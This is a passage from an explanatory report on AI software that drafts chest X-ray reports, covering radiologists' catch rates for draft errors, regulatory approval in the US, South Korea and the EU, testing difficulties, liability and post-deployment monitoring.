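| Reader | Catch rate | Errors if no good drafts are spoiled | Errors if 1% are spoiled |
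|---|---|---|---|
| Without drafts | – | 30 | 30 |
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 37 | 46 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 25 | 35 |
| Careful (assumed) | 80% | 9 | 19 |

If the radiologist introduces no errors into good drafts, working from drafts reduces errors when the radiologist catches more than 35% of the bad ones, since 46 × 0.65 is about 30. If the radiologist introduces errors into 1% of the good drafts, that threshold rises to 56%.

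The Northwestern saving of 29.4 seconds per report comes to 8.2 hours per 1,000 reports. Over those 1,000 reports, an inexperienced reader who spoils no good drafts makes seven more critical errors than without drafts, or one for every 70 minutes saved. A very experienced reader who spoils no good drafts makes five fewer. If the very experienced reader spoils 1% of good drafts, that reader makes five more than without drafts, or one for every 107 minutes saved.

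Checking drafts more slowly can be worth the extra time. If ten more seconds on each draft raised the catch rate from 19.8% to 45.5%, the extra checking would take up 2.8 of the 8.2 hours and prevent 12 critical errors, or about 14 minutes for each error prevented.

The result also depends on how the draft compares with the hospital's usual reports. In the Seoul emergency department, raters judged that 13.9% of the radiologists' reports had an unacceptable, clinically significant miss, compared with 24.5% of MAIRA-2's and 5.3% of AIRead's. Radiologists working from MAIRA-2's drafts would have to catch 43% of these errors to match their usual rate. With AIRead's drafts, their rate would be lower even if they signed every draft unread. However, the Seoul reports were unusually short, and the raters judged them strictly.

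The catch rate is the least certain number in the calculation. In the mammography experiment, three in ten of the later suggestions were wrong, whereas about one in 22 MAIRA-X drafts has a critical error. Radiologists who rarely see an error may become less alert to it, and the rising share of unedited approvals in Hong's second study is a possible sign of this. The model's errors may also be harder to catch than planted ones if they involve faint findings that radiologists tend to miss too, such as the small pneumothoraces at Northwestern. To measure its own catch rate, a hospital would need to keep every draft, have a second radiologist read a sample of the X-rays without seeing the drafts, and count how many of the draft errors remained in the signed reports.

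## Approval and monitoring in clinical use

Software that interprets X-rays to help with diagnosis counts as a medical device in the United States, the European Union and South Korea, and its maker needs official permission to sell it, even if the software did well in a study. By early December 2026, South Korea had approved one tool that drafts X-ray reports. The United States had approved none, although radiologists there were already using several in research studies.

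| Product | Maker | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| M4CXR | Deepnoid | Draft report | Approved in South Korea, 2026 |
| Cognita CXR | Cognita | Draft report | US Breakthrough designation, March 2026 |
| First Read | Aidoc | Draft report | US Breakthrough designation, June 2026 |
| Draft reporting software | Harrison.ai | Draft report | US Breakthrough designation, November 2026 |
| Chest XRay | DeepHealth | Marks on the image | US clearance, September 2026; a related version on sale in the EU |
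| Lunit INSIGHT CXR4 | Lunit | Detected findings | EU certificate, 2025 |

### United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most medical software through a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A Breakthrough Device Designation comes before that step and does not allow a company to sell the product. It gives the company regular contact with the agency, flexible trial design where appropriate, and a faster review (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The FDA has granted it to nearly 1,300 products and does not usually explain why a product qualified. Only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorization, according to a Harrison.ai press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

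Cognita, which belongs to the large practice Radiology Partners, received the designation in March 2026, and Aidoc received it in June. Reuter (2026), in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*, reports that First Read is meant to draft text on more than 100 findings. However, the designation that Palmer describes covers only the use of First Read to detect and describe four life-threatening findings.

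Harrison.ai received its designation in November for software that reads the current image together with prior exams, earlier reports and the patient's history. The company says that its drafts cut radiologists' reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, compared with reading without AI. In its own tests on 14 urgent or important findings, the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. Neither figure describes the final reports that radiologists signed. Some of the time saving may come from having ready-made text, since an empty template accounted for most of the time saved in Aachen.

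Companies may not sell a drafting tool in the US before the FDA authorizes it, but radiologists can use one in a study that an ethics board has approved. Palmer reported in June that Radiology Partners practices and Aidoc customers were doing this, so some American patients already have reports that began as drafts from an uncleared product. Hartford HealthCare also planned to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units. First Read and Harrison.ai's product were still investigational at the end of November, and no company appears to have announced a clearance for a drafting tool since June.

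The FDA is willing to clear some software built on foundation models, as it did with DeepHealth's Chest XRay in September 2026. The software marks suspected nodules, consolidation, and abnormalities in the middle of the chest or the space around the lungs (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026), but the radiologist still writes the report.

Clearance would not necessarily show how well radiologists perform with draft reports. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, a systematic review, found that 97% of the devices were cleared through the 510(k) pathway, which does not require independent clinical data, and that companies had tested only 56 of them with a human operator. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a wider review of 903 AI devices, in which only 8% of the clinical investigations were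 prospective and 2% were randomized.

### South Korea

South Korea approved M4CXR as a Class 3 device, the second-highest of its four risk classes. Deepnoid announced the approval on 26 June 2026, though Bizhankook's *Beyond Interpretation to Judgment* dates it to April. The software drafts a preliminary report covering 41 types of finding, including normal ones. Kim (2026), in *DEEPNOID Inc. to Generate Revenue in the Second Half of the Year*, reports that the company trained it on more than 10 million X-rays with their reports, and that a draft takes 2.3 seconds on average. Pusan National University Hospital, which has more than 1,200 beds, was the first hospital to sign a contract.

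The approval is based on a trial on archived X-rays from several hospitals. Kim (2026), in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval*, reports that the rate of wrong diagnoses in the drafts was non-inferior to the rate in radiologists' reports, meaning that it was not higher by more than a margin set in advance. This held overall and separately for outpatients, inpatients, emergency patients and health screening. Deepnoid's announcement gave neither the margin nor the error rates, and the result is hard to interpret without them. With a margin of four percentage points, for example, MAIRA-X would have counted as non-inferior in the Mayo Clinic study, although its reports had critical errors about one and a half times as often as the radiologists' reports. The Korean trial also tested the drafts alone, so it cannot show how many of their errors a radiologist would catch.

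Kwon (2025), an official at the South Korean ministry that approves medical devices, explains in the presentation *Regulatory Update on Medical Devices in the Republic of Korea* that a law in force since January 2025 lets companies submit several kinds of health data, where the old rules accepted only trials on patients. The ministry also published a guideline for generative AI devices that month. The law firm Shin & Kim's *식약처, 세계 최초 생성형 인공지능 의료기기 허가·심사 가이드라인 발표* (2025) calls it the first in the world. In the guideline, the ministry suggests RADPEER scores as clinical evidence and asks for warnings suited to generative AI, such as the need for a doctor to review the output. The guideline covers software that looks for signs of disease in a patient's data and writes them up, but not software that only transcribes and summarizes a doctor's dictation.

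Asia Business Daily reports that since 26 January 2026, South Korean hospitals have been able to use an officially "innovative" device as soon as the ministry approves it, if its clinical evaluation met international standards. Previously the device also had to pass a technology assessment that took 250 days. M4CXR has the innovative status, but it is unclear whether it took this faster route.

Korean chest radiologists have been more cautious than the ministry. For the position statement *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology had 20 specialists try a drafting tool on 60 X-rays and then answer a consensus survey. A blog post by jryoungw, *AI 기반 판독문 생성*, summarizes the results for six clinical settings. The panel reached positive agreement on only two points, that the tool is reliable for health screening and that its use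 for screening is appropriate in hospitals with radiologists if a radiologist validates every report. It reached no such agreement for emergency rooms, wards or intensive care. The ministry, by contrast, approved M4CXR on evidence that included emergency patients and inpatients, though the panel did not evaluate M4CXR and its sample of 60 X-rays was small.

Screening is the easiest setting for these models because most of the X-rays are normal (about 95% in Korean health checkups, according to Bizhankook). It is also where radiologists approve the longest runs of correct drafts before reaching a wrong one.

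### European Union

In the EU, a medical device needs a CE mark, which shows that it meets the Medical Device Regulation. Several chest X-ray products have one. Hospitals there use a CE-marked version of DeepHealth's software on more than 2.8 million exams a year. This version is built on the same foundation model as the American one. Lunit (2025) announced a certificate for INSIGHT CXR4, which detects 12 types of abnormality. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* names Prof. Valmed as the first device built on a language model to get a CE mark, in 2025. Prof. Valmed answers doctors' questions from guidelines and published studies and does not write X-ray reports. It is unclear whether any tool that drafts whole chest X-ray reports has a CE mark.

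The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI systems, but the EU has postponed them, so the medical device rules matter most for now. They already require makers to monitor their products after sale. According to the systematic review of FDA devices, makers may use monitoring systems developed for products without AI. The European Society of Radiology published its own proposals in December 2025 in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025).

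In the UK, the debate has moved on to whether AI could report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist checking the reports. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider this question in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*.

### Models that anyone can download

Hospital IT staff could install MedGemma or MAIRA-2 in an afternoon, but neither is a medical device. Google offers MedGemma as a starting point for developers to adapt and validate, and says its output is not meant to guide diagnosis or treatment directly. Microsoft shares MAIRA-2 for research, not clinical practice. Harrison.ai released Harrison.Rad 2, the successor to Harrison.Rad 1.5, for research use in November 2026.

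Most published evidence on report writing therefore concerns models that hospitals are not allowed to use on patients in their current form, while much less is public about the commercial drafting tools.

### Why a free-text report is hard to test

A detector for one finding answers a single yes-or-no question, and a few hundred X-rays with known answers are enough to estimate its sensitivity and specificity. A draft report makes many such decisions at once, so small error rates add up. Suppose a tool checks for four findings and wrongly reports each one in 1% of the patients who don't have it. If these errors are independent, about 4% of normal X-rays will get at least one false-positive finding. With 100 findings, 63% will. To bring that down to 5%, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.95% for every finding.

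Sensitivity is just as hard to establish, because many dangerous findings are rare. Nearly 100,000 X-rays at Northwestern included only 33 unexpected pneumothoraces that led a radiologist to contact the patient's doctors, so the software's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 85%. Louis Blankemeier, who runs Cognita, told Palmer that testing every finding separately "would be infeasible."

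A draft can also be wrong about a finding's location, its severity or how it compares with a prior exam. Radiologists disagree about which errors matter, and the automatic metrics that could replace their judgment are sensitive to wording. Eun Kyoung Hong, who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely, and that they differ a lot from one another.

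The software may change. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a 2026 review, points out that the FDA designed its approval routes for software that does one task and does not change. A generative model can produce different output when only the prompt changes. The FDA can approve a plan for future changes in advance, but few cleared devices have one, and the agency did not design these plans for generative AI.

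Regulators can test a tool on a few specific findings or on whole reports. A test of the four life-threatening findings in First Read's designation would be manageable, but it would leave most of the draft's text to weaker checks. The Korean trial counted wrong diagnoses across whole reports, but a tool could pass such a test while missing most cases of a rare emergency. The Korean ministry seems to doubt that testing is enough. In slides published by the regulators' forum IMDRF (2024), it gave generative AI as an example of a product that is difficult to evaluate directly, and put more weight on the company's responsibility and its systems for managing the product.

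### Who answers for a signed draft

Under current South Korean law, a doctor who approves an AI's findings is responsible if the diagnosis is wrong, the lawyer Kwon Min-ji told Bizhankook. A court would consider whether the doctor had breached the duty of care, given medical standards, the working conditions and the nature of the task. According to Bizhankook, liability in the US also centers on the judgment of licensed professionals, though debate is growing about how much of it hospitals and developers should bear.

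Senior radiologists are responsible for trainees' drafts in the same way, but they can learn what each trainee tends to miss and ask the trainee why a sentence is there. Both are harder with a model whose errors may change after an update.

Kim Sung-hyun, who directs a Korean radiology center and praises M4CXR, expects doctors to object to being blamed for interpretations they did not make. If hospitals buy drafting tools to save time, they will also expect radiologists to check more reports per hour, which leaves less time to find the errors in each one. Payment could also fall. Bizhankook notes that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, counts no physician work in its price for one AI test that detects eye disease. That test runs without a doctor's interpretation, so it is an imperfect precedent for draft reports that radiologists must check.

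Makers also stress the radiologist's control. According to Harrison.ai's announcement, the radiologist reviews, edits and approves every report. Hall (2026) reports in *Aidoc’s First Read X-Ray Reporting Software Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* that Aidoc has acknowledged that AI reporting can involve errors and automation bias. Requiring a signature makes clear who is liable, but it does not help the radiologist notice when a report omits a pneumothorax.

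### Monitoring drafts after installation

Hospitals can most easily monitor a model by tracking how much radiologists edit its drafts. A sudden rise in editing probably means there is a problem with the model or its inputs. A slow fall is ambiguous, because the drafts may be improving or the radiologists may be checking less. Like the word-overlap metrics, a count of edited words gives less weight to changing "left" to "right" than to rewording a paragraph to suit the hospital's style. It would be more useful to count separately the edits that add, remove or move a finding.

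The share of drafts that describe a normal chest is also easy to track. A model can produce a normal draft from a blank image, so a jump in normal drafts from one X-ray machine could reveal a failed image transfer the same day it happens.

Neither measure can detect an error that the radiologist also overlooked. To find such errors, a hospital needs a discrepancy audit, the same kind of blinded second reading that would measure its catch rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of critical errors from 3% to 6% of signed reports, the hospital would need to audit about 750 reports from before it installed the tool and 750 from after. At 50 reports a month, the second set alone would take 15 months.

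A small audit is more useful if hospitals choose exams where errors are likely or dangerous, such as those with breathing tubes, but the audit then no longer estimates the overall error rate. Hospitals can also use the CT scans that many emergency patients have on the same day, as the Seoul researchers did. Software could flag disagreements between the signed X-ray report and the CT report, and a radiologist would then decide which findings were visible on the X-ray.

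Incident reports are a poor substitute for audits because missed findings often go undiscovered and so rarely lead to a report. Harrison.ai says its products have processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries without a reported serious incident. Most of that record must come from its detection software, since its drafting software is investigational.

Model updates need their own checks. The Korean guideline notes that a company's product may rely on a foundation model that someone else can upgrade at any time, and the ministry plans to regulate the foundation model only when it is part of the product. Before an update goes live, a hospital could run the new version on a few hundred stored exams, including its known difficult cases, and have radiologists review the drafts whose findings changed. It would also need to record the model version, prompt and settings with every draft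 to trace repeated errors to their cause. Researchers often don't report these details. The 2026 review on agentic AI cites a check of 246 radiology studies of language models, in which 27.6% gave the exact model version and 41.1% gave the full prompts.

*Mapping the generative era* recommends audit trails, automatic flags for anomalies, mandatory escalation of critical findings and "zero-tolerance thresholds" for critical errors. Zero tolerance could reasonably mean that the hospital investigates every critical error it finds and decides beforehand what would make it stop using the AI drafts. It cannot mean zero errors, since reviewers found critical errors in radiologists' own reports at the Mayo Clinic.
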